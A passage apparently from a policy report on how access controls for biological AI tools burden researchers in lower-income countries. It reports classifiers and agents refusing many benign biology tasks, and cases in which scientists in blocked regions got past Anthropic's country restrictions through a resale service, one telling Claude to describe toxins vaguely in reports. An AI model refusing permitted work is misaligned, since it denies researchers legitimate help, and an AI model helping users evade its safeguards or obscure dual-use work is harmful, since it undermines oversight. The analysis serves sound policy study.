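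But their scientists may not be able to share CEPI's account. OpenAI's general rules limit each approval to internal work by authorised staff and forbid an organisation to offer the model to outside users through its own product or service. So CEPI couldn't build GPT-Rosalind into its planned Pandemic Preparedness Engine and offer the Engine to vaccine developers in Senegal or Indonesia unless OpenAI made an exception. Otherwise, each developer would have to apply for itself.

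Judging by OpenAI's own tests in June, a laboratory that is refused access to GPT-Rosalind loses little for ordinary science. The model scored 27.5 per cent on a set of medicinal chemistry tasks, against 25.1 per cent for GPT-5.5, the general model it was built on. In genomics the scores were 21.6 and 20.4 per cent. The gap was wider for practical laboratory work, at 63.2 against 55.8 per cent. Anyone can also use OpenAI's free life-science plug-ins, which connect its ordinary models to more than 50 biological databases and tools.

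Those scores are less informative about researchers who work on dangerous pathogens. They want special access mainly because an ordinary model may refuse their questions, and a test of chemistry or genomics wouldn't reveal those refusals. The June figures also predate GPT-6 Rosalind Research, so the gap between approved and unapproved users may have grown since.

### Anthropic's country list

Anthropic serves only the countries on a list it publishes, which omits China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It explains the exclusions only in general terms, citing the legal, regulatory and security risks of operating in those countries. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies that are more than half owned by firms from excluded countries, wherever they operate. It argued that a government such as China's could compel those firms to hand over data or cooperate with its intelligence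 services.

National income doesn't fully explain which countries Anthropic supports. Russia is excluded although it counts as a high-income country, while India, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Malawi have all been on the supported list. But in 2025 Anthropic also left out several poor countries that few people would describe as technological rivals of the United States, including Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Myanmar, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

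The Democratic Republic of the Congo has had more Ebola outbreaks than any other country and has long dealt with mpox, so its virologists have as good a reason as anyone to want help with viral genetics. War and sanctions make some of the excluded countries difficult places to do business, and there would be few paying customers, but neither has much to do with whether a particular scientist in Kinshasa is dangerous. OpenAI served Ethiopia in the same period, which suggests that American law didn't require Anthropic to stay out.

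A country block is also cruder than any of the checks in NTI's framework. It applies to schoolteachers as well as virologists, and to questions about English grammar as well as questions about influenza. A scientist living in a blocked country can't gain access by showing a passport, a grant or a letter from a well-known university.

### Which biology questions do the models refuse?

Users in supported countries face a different restriction. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation and stop it if the content looks dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed these protections narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and described the step as precautionary.

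The restrictions are now broader. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, so the company mainly had to stop novices from recreating known weapons. It can't say the same of its current models, so it launched the newest ones, most notably Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of "dual-use" biology, meaning work with both peaceful and harmful uses. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, according to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026).

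This change shifted more of the safeguards' burden onto working scientists, who are rarely affected by a filter against novices seeking anthrax. A filter that covers dual-use research will often interfere with virologists' work, because much of it has some conceivable harmful application.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped re-examine the novice trial, has built a benchmark called BioTIER, with 542 prompts in three tiers. SecureBio also uses it to track how many benign questions models refuse. A company can always make its model look safer by having it refuse more, so this count is needed to check whether the model's filter is blocking harmless questions along with dangerous ones.

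A refusal rate for a fixed set of prompts doesn't show whether people in some countries are refused more often than people in others. There is no obvious reason for a difference when they ask the same thing in the same words, since classifiers work from the content of the conversation. But no company seems to have published refusals by country, so it remains an assumption that the rates are the same.

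The effect could still be uneven, because people in different places ask about different things. The Malaysian team studying melioidosis works on a pathogen from the Australia Group's list because the disease is common there, while a cancer biologist in Amsterdam may go years without typing a listed pathogen's name. A filter that reacts to such names would interrupt the Malaysian team far more often, even if its designers never considered geography.

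Exemptions for vetted users could reduce this problem. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could relax its biology protections for approved customers with legitimate dual-use work. By September 2026 it had concluded that trusted-user programmes were the only safe way to provide frontier biological capabilities, and that they would have to rely on information about a user's account and institution. Researchers at established institutions will find it easier to supply that information, as they do for DNA orders. An exemption presumably wouldn't help someone in a country Anthropic doesn't serve.

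### Five cases from September 2026

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a description of five cases in which scientists in blocked regions had used Claude for research that, in its view, could support the development of biological weapons. The company believed it was the first to publish evidence of this kind. It did not name the countries, institutions or people involved, because the researchers were working scientists and it was not alleging that they meant any harm.

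The first case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that might make chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne disease that can cause severe pain for months, and no drug is licensed to treat it. The research might lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic was worried partly because the work would take place at a military research institute, although the applicants appeared to be civilians.

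Anthropic's investigators looked further and found a service that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic closed the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The service was back within days. Claude later helped edit some of the chikungunya group's research output, and Anthropic inferred from this that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

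In the second case, a researcher at what Anthropic called a credible institution exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals and why they can damage organs beyond the lungs. These viruses have killed roughly half the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread easily between humans. Anthropic thought the researcher's plans were at a very early stage. Its classifiers had blocked the researcher from using its stronger models for this work, and it judged that the weaker ones had given mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

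In the third case, someone used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, disable the immune system. The draft included the hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The applicants, at a state-linked infectious disease laboratory, proposed to weaken a virus by removing one of its genes. The classifiers let the request through because the stated aim was to make the virus less harmful. Anthropic was concerned that knowing which genes disable the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to strengthen a virus.

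The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher compiled a catalogue of venom molecules and built a system to generate improved versions. The stated purpose was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but some of the molecules cause paralysis and derive from export-controlled toxins. Another researcher redesigned several toxins on a computer for a national research programme. That project also covered a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus, and the researcher told Claude to describe the toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports.

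Anthropic's classifiers let most of this toxin work through by design, because the company built them to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for breaking its rule on supported regions. A scientist in Boston who asked the same questions about venom would not have broken that rule and might have kept their account.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. The company concluded that researchers linked to states of concern were routinely bypassing its controls to use Claude for dual-use projects, often knowing that the work was dual-use. It did not conclude that Claude was helping anyone towards an imminent attack.

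### What did the scientists want?

Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the situation was "incredibly nuanced" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Klein didn't know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya work, but he thought a military institution doing such research was a concern in itself.

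Some outside experts who saw the report before publication were less hesitant. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence now at the Council on Strategic Risks, described the cases as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He wanted companies to limit such models to trusted researchers and deny them to scientists from Russia, China and North Korea. Susan Monarez, who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, thought the findings gave real-world support to fears that people with bad intentions could hide behind legitimate-looking research.

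Others read the same cases differently. Céline Gounder, an American doctor and epidemiologist, covered the findings in her newsletter on the day they were published. In it, Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons policy at George Mason University, urged caution about the findings. Another expert, whom Gounder did not name, suggested that the users might only want what their peers in the United States and the European Union already have.

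Weber's description goes further than the published evidence. Anthropic never called these scientists weapons developers and explicitly says it does not assert harmful intent. Weber may have drawn on long experience in government, but outsiders can't check the claim because Anthropic named neither the countries nor the institutions.

Several features of the cases fit the innocent explanation well. Scientists everywhere ask AI models to draft grants, tidy up papers and analyse data, and that is much of what these users did. Western laboratories have done comparable experiments. In 2011, groups in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, both with US government funding, reported that they had made bird flu viruses spread through the air between ferrets. Many scientists thought the experiments reckless, and the US government later paused funding for such work, but few accused either group of building a weapon.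 Armies also have defensive reasons to study viruses, and the US military has laboratories that do so.

The users' secrecy is weaker evidence of bad intent than it appears, because anyone in a blocked country has to conceal their location to use Claude, whatever they study. The vague progress reports are harder to explain innocently, since the researcher was also obscuring the toxin and the proteins. Even that could reflect a state programme's normal confidentiality rules.

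The innocent explanation also has a serious weakness, because the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, whose thousands of researchers mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If a state organised a similar programme today, its junior virologists might use Claude just as these users did, and sincerely describe their work as peaceful.

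So a company can't reliably tell the two apart from a conversation, and Anthropic chose to refuse when in doubt. That seems defensible for research on making influenza spread between mammals, where a mistake could be catastrophic and a cautious company might well refuse a Dutch scientist too. Refusal is harder to defend on biosecurity grounds for the ordinary civilian projects that made up most of the 35. The country block would have excluded them no matter how harmless they were.

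The episode is only limited evidence about lower-income states in general. The phrase "adversarial state institutions" suggests a few rivals of the United States, some of which are middle-income countries with large scientific establishments. Anthropic's list had also excluded Ethiopia and the Congo, but nothing in the five cases indicates that anyone there was misusing Claude for biology.

### Models and data that developers withheld

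Developers of biological AI tools have occasionally withheld a model or part of its training data from everyone. In September 2024, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProteo, a model that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target, had produced working binders for seven targets, including a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. The company released neither the code nor the weights, citing biosecurity, and promised to share the work in stages, beginning with selected outside researchers.

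Binders of this kind could be valuable in poorer countries. In January 2025, researchers in Seattle and Denmark reported that proteins they had designed with RFdiffusion protected mice from lethal snake toxins. Snakebite kills tens of thousands of people a year, mostly in rural Asia and Africa, and existing antivenoms are expensive and hard to store. The loss of AlphaProteo is less serious because RFdiffusion was already free to download, and a Swiss-led group has since released another capable open tool, BindCraft. A laboratory in Lagos that wants to design a binder is more likely to lack processors, or the money to make and test its designs, than a suitable model.

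EvolutionaryScale, an American start-up, partly restricted access to ESM3, a model that can generate new proteins. In June 2024 it announced three sizes but let people download only the smallest, which has 1.4 billion weights compared with 98 billion in the largest. It offered the larger two through its own servers. The company also removed many viral and toxin sequences from the small model's training data. Restricting downloads served its commercial interests as well as biosecurity, since a firm that wants to sell access to its best model has little reason to give it away. For researchers in lower-income states, the larger models have the same strengths and weaknesses as other hosted tools.

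The Arc Institute instead published the full Evo 2 model but kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Users can therefore download Evo 2 without any check, and a geneticist in Nairobi can use it to interpret a human mutation just as well as a geneticist in California.

The omission applies to every user, but it matters most to people who work on those viruses, some of which circulate mainly in lower-income states. Lassa fever is endemic in parts of West Africa, and Nipah virus causes repeated outbreaks in Bangladesh and India. In East Africa, plant viruses destroy much of the cassava that many families depend on. A Nigerian group that wanted to use Evo 2 to judge which Lassa virus mutations deserved attention would get little help from it, while a Boston group studying inherited heart disease would be unaffected.

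Rich countries also have many virologists, who lose the same function but are more likely to have alternatives, including large private datasets and the computing power to train their own models. A Nigerian laboratory may have virus samples but lack the computing power to train a model.

Specialised tools can fill part of the gap. EVEscape, which predicts immune escape, has been applied to Lassa and Nipah as well as influenza and HIV, and the work was published openly. But RAND's priority tools include models of this kind. If EVEscape's successors were restricted, people studying Lassa virus, who have already lost the general tool, could lose the specialised one too.

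Withholding a model or its training data may not reliably stop a capability from spreading. That weakens the security case for leaving viruses out of the training data, but the omission still limits researchers who use the model as published. The Arc Institute could help them by offering a hosted version trained on more viruses to vetted scientists, including those who work where the diseases are endemic, though someone would still have to decide which scientists to trust.

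## Do export controls reach biological AI models?

Export controls hardly reach biological AI models so far. As of early December 2026, no export control appears to name these models, and US law does not restrict open-weight models because their developers have already published them. Governments do control several things used alongside the models, including unpublished know-how about dangerous pathogens, some DNA-synthesis software, certain laboratory instruments and advanced chips. US officials aimed the recent rules mainly at China, but the rules also affect some lower-income states.

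### How an export licence works

A dual-use export control covers things with both civil and military uses. The American system matters most because many of the leading tools and nearly all the best chips come from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods, software and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. The biological part of the list is fairly short. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts about 150 pathogens and toxins on the American lists, including the export list.

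If an item is on the list, the exporter next checks its destination. The bureau sorts countries into overlapping groups, from close partners to countries under a US arms embargo. Depending on the item and the group, the exporter may need no licence, qualify for a standing exception, or have to apply for a licence. Officials review some applications with a presumption of approval, some with a presumption of denial, and the rest case by case.

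Export controls also depend on the buyer's identity and plans. The bureau's Entity List names organisations that need a licence even for items that other buyers in the same country can get without one. American citizens also may not knowingly support biological weapons work anywhere in the world, even if they use no controlled items, so it is already illegal for them to help a weapons programme run AlphaFold.

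Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, give the example of proprietary information about how to produce Nipah virus. Suppose Dr Visser and Dr Banda, the Dutch and Malawian virologists, both take jobs at a company in Boston. An American colleague could probably show Dr Visser this information without a licence, because the Commerce Department has easier terms for citizens of Australia Group countries. The company would usually have to apply for a licence before anyone could show it to Dr Banda.

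The State Department runs a stricter system for military technology, including biological agents designed or modified for use as weapons. Even Dr Visser would need permission under its rules.

### Why most open-weight models escape

The Commerce Department's export regulations do not apply to published information. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* (2024), technology or software counts as published if someone has released it to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". *Publicly Available*, a guide from the US national laboratory SLAC, lists posting on a public website as one way to do this. A geneticist in Nairobi can therefore download Evo 2 or Boltz-1 without a licence, and the American developers did not need one to put them online.

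The exclusion applies regardless of what a model can do, so it covers the more worrying tools as well as the harmless ones. A second exclusion covers the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, so university groups can often share an unfinished model with colleagues abroad. The Australia Group's lists make similar allowances for public information and basic research, so the position in Europe is not very different.

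The US government has narrowed the exclusion before. Since 2020 it has controlled ready-to-print computer files for guns even when someone posts them on the internet. It could do the same for the weights of a dangerous biological model.

Managed access may have the awkward effect of bringing a model under American export law. Under NTI's framework, people who download a model above level 1 may not share it freely. Because of that restriction, the model would probably not count as published. An American developer could therefore keep a tool outside export law by giving it to everyone instead of checking its users.

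Today this makes little difference to most countries, because American exporters can send unlisted software to almost anyone except embargoed countries, organisations on the Entity List and people they know to be working on weapons. It would matter much more if the government listed biological models without changing the exclusion for published ones. Developers who restricted access would then need licences to give foreign users access, and they could avoid this requirement by publishing the weights.

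People who use a model through a website do not receive its weights, but its answers can contain controlled technology. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel point out that a model trained only on public papers could combine them into something new, which might not count as published. If the model gave a foreign user controlled instructions for making a toxin, the company hosting it could be responsible for an unlicensed export. They see some benefit in this risk, because it gives companies a reason to test their models. The risk is also a reason for companies to block more questions about listed pathogens.

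### The nearest precedents

Governments have come closest to controlling biological AI tools with four sets of rules. Three remain in force.

| Control | Date | What it covers | Lower-income states affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group and US controls on DNA-synthesiser software | 2021 | Software for certain automated machines that make DNA | Nearly all those outside the Australia Group |
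| US rule on laboratory instruments | January 2025 | Advanced flow cytometers and some mass spectrometers | Mainly China, Pakistan and embargoed countries such as Myanmar and the Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| US AI diffusion rule | January 2025, withdrawn in May 2025 | Advanced chips and the weights of the largest closed models | All of them, since none was in the favoured tier |
| US rule on remote use of chips | November 2026 | Advanced chips, including those that foreign companies use through data centres | China and other embargoed countries, plus Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand |

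The control on DNA-synthesiser software is the most similar in purpose. In 2021 the Australia Group added software that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data to its control list, and the United States adopted the control that October. It applies to software for listed synthesisers, which are machines that turn a digital sequence into physical DNA. Evo 2 can write a DNA sequence but does not operate such a machine, so the control doesn't appear to cover it. A company that built a genome model into its synthesiser's software would have a harder time arguing that the control doesn't apply.

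American exporters need a licence to send this software to any country outside the Australia Group. India and Mexico are members, so the requirement does not apply to exports to their laboratories, but it does apply to exports to Malawi, Bangladesh and Indonesia. A laboratory that waits weeks for DNA to arrive from abroad would find its own synthesiser particularly useful.

The instrument rule of 16 January 2025 is the clearest case of a government citing biological AI to justify an export control. The rule covers flow cytometers, which measure several features of individual cells as they pass through a laser beam, if they have at least 26 detectors or channels or are designed for spectral analysis. It also covers mass spectrometers specially designed to analyse whole proteins. In *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security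 argued that these instruments produce large, high-quality datasets, which other countries could use to train AI for military purposes, possibly including biological weapons.

This reasoning resembles the argument for Biosecurity Data Levels, but the instrument rule affects much more than data about viruses. It restricts instruments that produce data about any cell or protein, including cells and proteins from cancer patients.

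The rule changes little for most lower-income states. It requires a licence for exports to every country outside a small group of close partners, but a standing exception covers most of those countries, including Malawi, Kenya and Bangladesh. The exception does not cover Iraq or Pakistan. By default, the bureau refuses applications for countries such as China and Myanmar. It decides case by case on applications for Pakistan and for embargoed countries it regards as less of a threat, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Medical devices that US regulators have cleared for sale are exempt, and the simpler cytometers that clinics use to monitor HIV patients have far fewer than 26 detectors. The rule is more likely to affect a research institute in Karachi that wants the best instrument for studying immune cells. The White House budget office cleared a final version in December 2025,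 according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025).

The AI diffusion rule went further by putting model weights on the American control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up three tiers of countries. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, all high-income. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China. Every other country was in the middle tier.

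Each buyer in the middle group of countries could still have received the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100s, then a standard chip for training AI, every year without a licence. Larger orders would have counted towards a national limit of about 50,000 until the end of 2027, although approved data-centre companies could have received more. A biology institute in Malawi would not have come near either limit.

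The terms for model weights were much stricter. The bureau would have presumed denial for exports to any country outside the top tier, except by companies based in top-tier countries. An American company could therefore have kept a model's weights in a secure data centre in Nairobi, while a Kenyan company in the same city would normally have been refused. The rule did not restrict hosted access, so both could have used the model over the internet.

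The control on weights would not have covered biological AI tools, even though the bureau cited models trained on biological sequences as an example of the danger. The control applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴, about 2 per cent of that. Its weights are also public, and the rule exempted published weights because the bureau judged that their benefits outweighed the risks for now.

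A threshold for biological models would have to be much lower. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one at 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but it only required developers to report to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Computing power is a poor guide to danger in biology, since a small model trained on data from certain virus experiments could be more worrying than a large one trained on ordinary proteins.

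Exporters never had to comply with the diffusion rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before its main requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. Industry and US allies had protested, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The bureau formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, on 19 November 2026.

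It did so as part of a new rule on chips. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, which the older controls on shipments did little to prevent. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or an embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, far more than a biologist needs to run a protein model.

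The same rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, none of which is under an arms embargo. All but Singapore are lower-income states. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, determined that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). American companies operating in these countries can use an exemption if their suppliers report the sales. A Malaysian university that orders a server with the most advanced chips may have to wait for a licence.

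### Proposals to go further

The nearest current proposal covers what biological AI tools produce. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of three US senators and two representatives introduced bills to require a licence to export digital sequences of synthetic DNA to countries such as China and Russia, as Nellis (2025) reported in *Synthetic DNA Sequences Targeted for Export Controls*. Senator Tom Cotton, one of the sponsors, argued for protecting American research and intellectual property from "Communist China". The bills appear not to have become law, and they will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

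A control on sequences would affect scientists who use AI to design DNA, even though the model would remain free to download. An American group might need a licence to email a new enzyme's sequence to a partner in Shanghai, but not to tell the partner which open tool produced it. Cotton argues for the bills mainly on grounds of competition, so his argument applies as much to harmless but valuable sequences as to dangerous ones.

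There seems to be no current US proposal to add biological AI models themselves to export control lists. The Congressional Research Service mentions none in its overview of 16 November 2026, although it describes several other bills on AI and biology. No such proposal from the EU, the UK or the Australia Group is widely known either, but the Australia Group's deliberations are confidential, so it could be considering one that isn't public. The EU and the UK take most of their biological controls from the group's lists, so a decision by the group could spread quickly.

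One US research policy treats computer models differently depending on the country involved. In July 2026 the White House published rules to stop dangerous experiments on pathogens. They allow purely computational research, including developing software that could help design new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as one in a country of concern. The rules could affect a joint project in a similar way to an export control, although they are not one.

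Adding biological models to export control lists would require defining them. The existing lists name particular microbes, toxins and machines. CSIS argues that fixed lists are inadequate because AI could design a dangerous organism that is not on them. This overstates how easily AI can do so at present, but the difficulty with fixed lists is real. A rule that named particular models would soon be out of date, while one that covered every model able to design proteins would include a great deal of ordinary drug research.

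### Do the controls affect only rivals?

American officials say they aim these controls at a few adversaries. When the Commerce Department announced the instrument rule, Alan Estevez, then its under secretary for industry and security, said the department had designed it "to focus on countries of concern" while preserving responsible use elsewhere (*Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology*, 2025). The exception for most developing countries supports this, as do the diffusion rule's allowance for small chip orders and its lack of restrictions on hosted access.

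But a control aimed at China can also affect countries that trade with it. Exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand now need licences because the chips might be re-exported. The US arms-embargo list, which the bureau uses in its rules on chips and instruments, also includes the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and South Sudan. Few people regard these countries as rivals in AI, and they are listed mostly because of wars or political violence.

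Data-centre operators could also apply the November rule more widely than they need to. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping customers from embargoed countries separate from other customers. A small operator might find it simpler to refuse all customers from those countries, including a Congolese laboratory that wants to use one chip for an afternoon. The rule is too new for anyone to know whether this is happening.

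A country with enough diplomatic weight can negotiate better terms. In July 2026, after an agreement with Washington on AI, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from two restricted groups to a favoured one, which lets its government and approved companies obtain advanced chips without a licence. Malawi has much less to offer in such a negotiation.

Delays affect friendly countries as well as rivals. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel estimate that a first licence for biological information can take a month or more, though the government can then approve repeated transfers for several years. The Bureau of Industry and Security also became slower on average during 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The law firm links the slowdown partly to staff turnover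 and a long government shutdown.

The bureau expected the instrument rule alone to generate about 1,170 more licences a year. It estimated the extra paperwork at around 580 hours, or half an hour per application, not counting the time buyers spend waiting. These averages do not show whether applications for lower-income states take longer.

There is less evidence that suppliers refuse customers they could legally serve, though they have reason to be cautious. Miller & Chevalier describes a case in which Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed exports. In another, the German company Bosch faced a penalty of about $36 million after its small compliance team failed to deal with a change in the rules. Neither case involved biology or a buyer in a poor country, but a supplier of laboratory instruments might still reasonably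 decide that one sale to an unfamiliar institute in Pakistan isn't worth the risk. No one seems to have counted the orders that suppliers turn down through excessive caution.

Foreign experts may also miss out on work inside American AI companies. Testers write dangerous questions to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and the questions and recorded answers may both contain controlled information. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel explain that a company with just weeks to test a model may be tempted to use only American testers instead of waiting for licences. In October 2025 OpenAI complained to the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI has an interest in lighter regulation, but the delay it described follows from how the rules work.

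The problem is worse for experts from most lower-income states. The Commerce Department's easier terms can cover a tester from Canada or the Netherlands, but usually not one from Nigeria or Bangladesh. Neither the companies nor the government appears to have published how many people this excludes. A company that avoids the paperwork could test its model's answers about Lassa or Nipah virus without anyone who has worked where those diseases occur.

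## Do the controls fall hardest on lower-income states?

Researchers at little-known institutes in lower-income states probably face a higher chance of refusal than researchers at famous universities, although no one has measured the difference. It is less clear whether they also lose more research, because many of them lack the money, computing power or laboratory supplies to make full use of a controlled tool. The controls matter most to people who study dangerous local pathogens and to people in countries that companies or governments block outright.

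### Refusals and lost research

"Hardest" could mean that legitimate researchers in these states are more likely to be refused, or that they lose more research as a result. A researcher's chance of a wrongful refusal can be estimated by multiplying the chance of needing a controlled tool by the chance that whoever controls it wrongly refuses access. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

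| Invented example | Chance of needing a controlled tool | Chance of wrongful refusal | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich university | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Poor institute | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Poor institute studying a locally endemic virus | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Out of every 1,000 researchers, 2 at the rich university would be wrongly refused, compared with 15 at the poor institute and 90 at the institute studying the virus. The virus institute's rate is 45 times the university's because reviewers are 7.5 times as likely to misjudge its researchers, who also need controlled tools six times as often. If virologists at the rich university needed the tools just as often, 12 in 1,000 would be wrongly refused (0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012), close to the 15 in 1,000 for ordinary researchers at the poor institute.

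Comparing the share of research lost can give a different answer. Suppose the virus institute has so few reagents and staff that only one in ten of its refused projects would have gone ahead even with the tool, while all of the rich university's refused virology projects would have. The institute then loses 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009 of its projects, and the university's virologists lose 0.012 of theirs. The institute's researchers are far more likely to be refused, but the university's virologists lose a slightly larger share of their research.

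Counting every project equally may understate the institute's loss. If hardly anyone else studies the virus, cancelling the institute's project could leave a question unanswered for years, whereas a competitor might soon finish what the rich university had to drop. The calculation also leaves out delays and people who never apply because they expect a refusal.

### What has anyone measured?

No one has published real values for these inputs. The share of biologists who need a controlled tool is unknown and will change as the rules do. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, says it is an open question whether limits on training data should cover only human pathogens or much more of biology. Broader limits would require more researchers to ask for permission.

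Refusal rates by country are not available for AI models or for DNA orders. A full count would not show how many refusals were wrongful unless someone also examined the applicants. No one seems to have followed refused researchers to see which projects they abandoned. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, has asked AI companies to publish statistics on how the world's poorest people use their models, and these could include refusals.

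The nearest evidence comes from tests of how often general-purpose models refuse biology questions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set differed mainly in their target. One set involved designing a protein to bind to one of three targets: a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. When the target came from a pathogen that requires high containment or that the World Health Organization considers a priority, Anthropic's four models refused 93.1 per cent of requests, while other companies' models refused 16.5 per cent. For harmless human proteins, the figures were 43.8 and 12.9 per cent.

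Tuberculosis, like melioidosis, is mainly a disease of lower-income states, so such a filter can affect those states more even if it treats every user alike. The test, run in May 2026, did not vary the user's country, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. One task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might. Agents refused between 7 and 74 per cent of these tasks, depending on the model and the software running it. Most refusals came from filters that blocked the request before the model began reasoning. Nearly every combination of model and software refused the routine tasks more often than tasks with a real hazard hidden in an attached file, which suggests that the filters were reacting to alarming words.

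Not all of those refusals were mistakes, since Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe. Several of these researchers work for LatchBio, which sells software to biologists and would benefit if models refused fewer requests. But Weidener and colleagues also found that some models often refuse harmless requests.

### How the controls compare

The effect of a content filter depends mostly on what a person studies, while the effect of an identity check depends on where they work. A country block makes refusal certain for everyone who obeys it. A researcher in a blocked country with the invented 0.10 chance of needing a tool would therefore have a burden of 0.10, higher than the virus institute's 0.09.

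| Control | What triggers refusal | Countries most exposed | Can the researcher appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | No recognised institution, work email or public record | Those with many new or little-known institutes, especially in sub-Saharan Africa | NTI's framework provides no appeal |
| Trusted-access programme | Weak computer security, missing safety policies or an unconvincing purpose | Those where few institutions have compliance staff | OpenAI guarantees none |
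| Country block | Location or, at Anthropic, majority ownership | US rivals, plus some poor or war-torn states | No route for individuals |
| Withheld weights | Nothing personal, since the developer refuses everyone | Those with poor connections or too little computing power to build a substitute | No decision to appeal, though the developer may share the model with partners |
| Withheld data | Work on the pathogens that the developer left out | Those where the pathogens circulate, such as Nigeria for Lassa virus | None for omitted data, but the Biosecurity Data Level proposal includes appeals over access |
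| Export licence | The item, destination, buyer or intended use | China and embargoed states, plus most non-members of the Australia Group for DNA-synthesiser software | Yes in the United States, though usually through the exporter |

When a control does not name countries, a poor institute may find it hard to prove that the control puts it at a disadvantage. Soon after OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, the Pakistani group Digital Rights Foundation raised the related question of who defines a "legitimate" user, particularly when the researcher works outside a Western institution (*Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns*, 2026).

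*Know Your Scientist* (2026) recommends that research institutions vouch for their own researchers, while developers screen the tools' outputs and watch for suspicious behaviour. Their vouching could help a young scientist at a national university in Ghana, if developers trusted the university. It would do much less for someone at a clinic or start-up that developers did not recognise.

### Is permission the main obstacle?

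Magaña and colleagues distinguish "open access" to a tool from "open utility", the ability to put it to use. Everyone has access to AlphaFold 2, but not everyone can put it to use. On this view, the main obstacles are money, equipment and training, and loosening the controls would achieve little by itself.

Computing power is very unevenly distributed. In June 2025 high-income countries had 77 per cent of the world's capacity in shared commercial data centres, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. Low-income countries, with 9 per cent of the world's people, had less than 0.1 per cent. Only 32 countries have large data centres for AI, and almost none of them are in Africa or South America, according to Oxford data reported by the NZ Herald.

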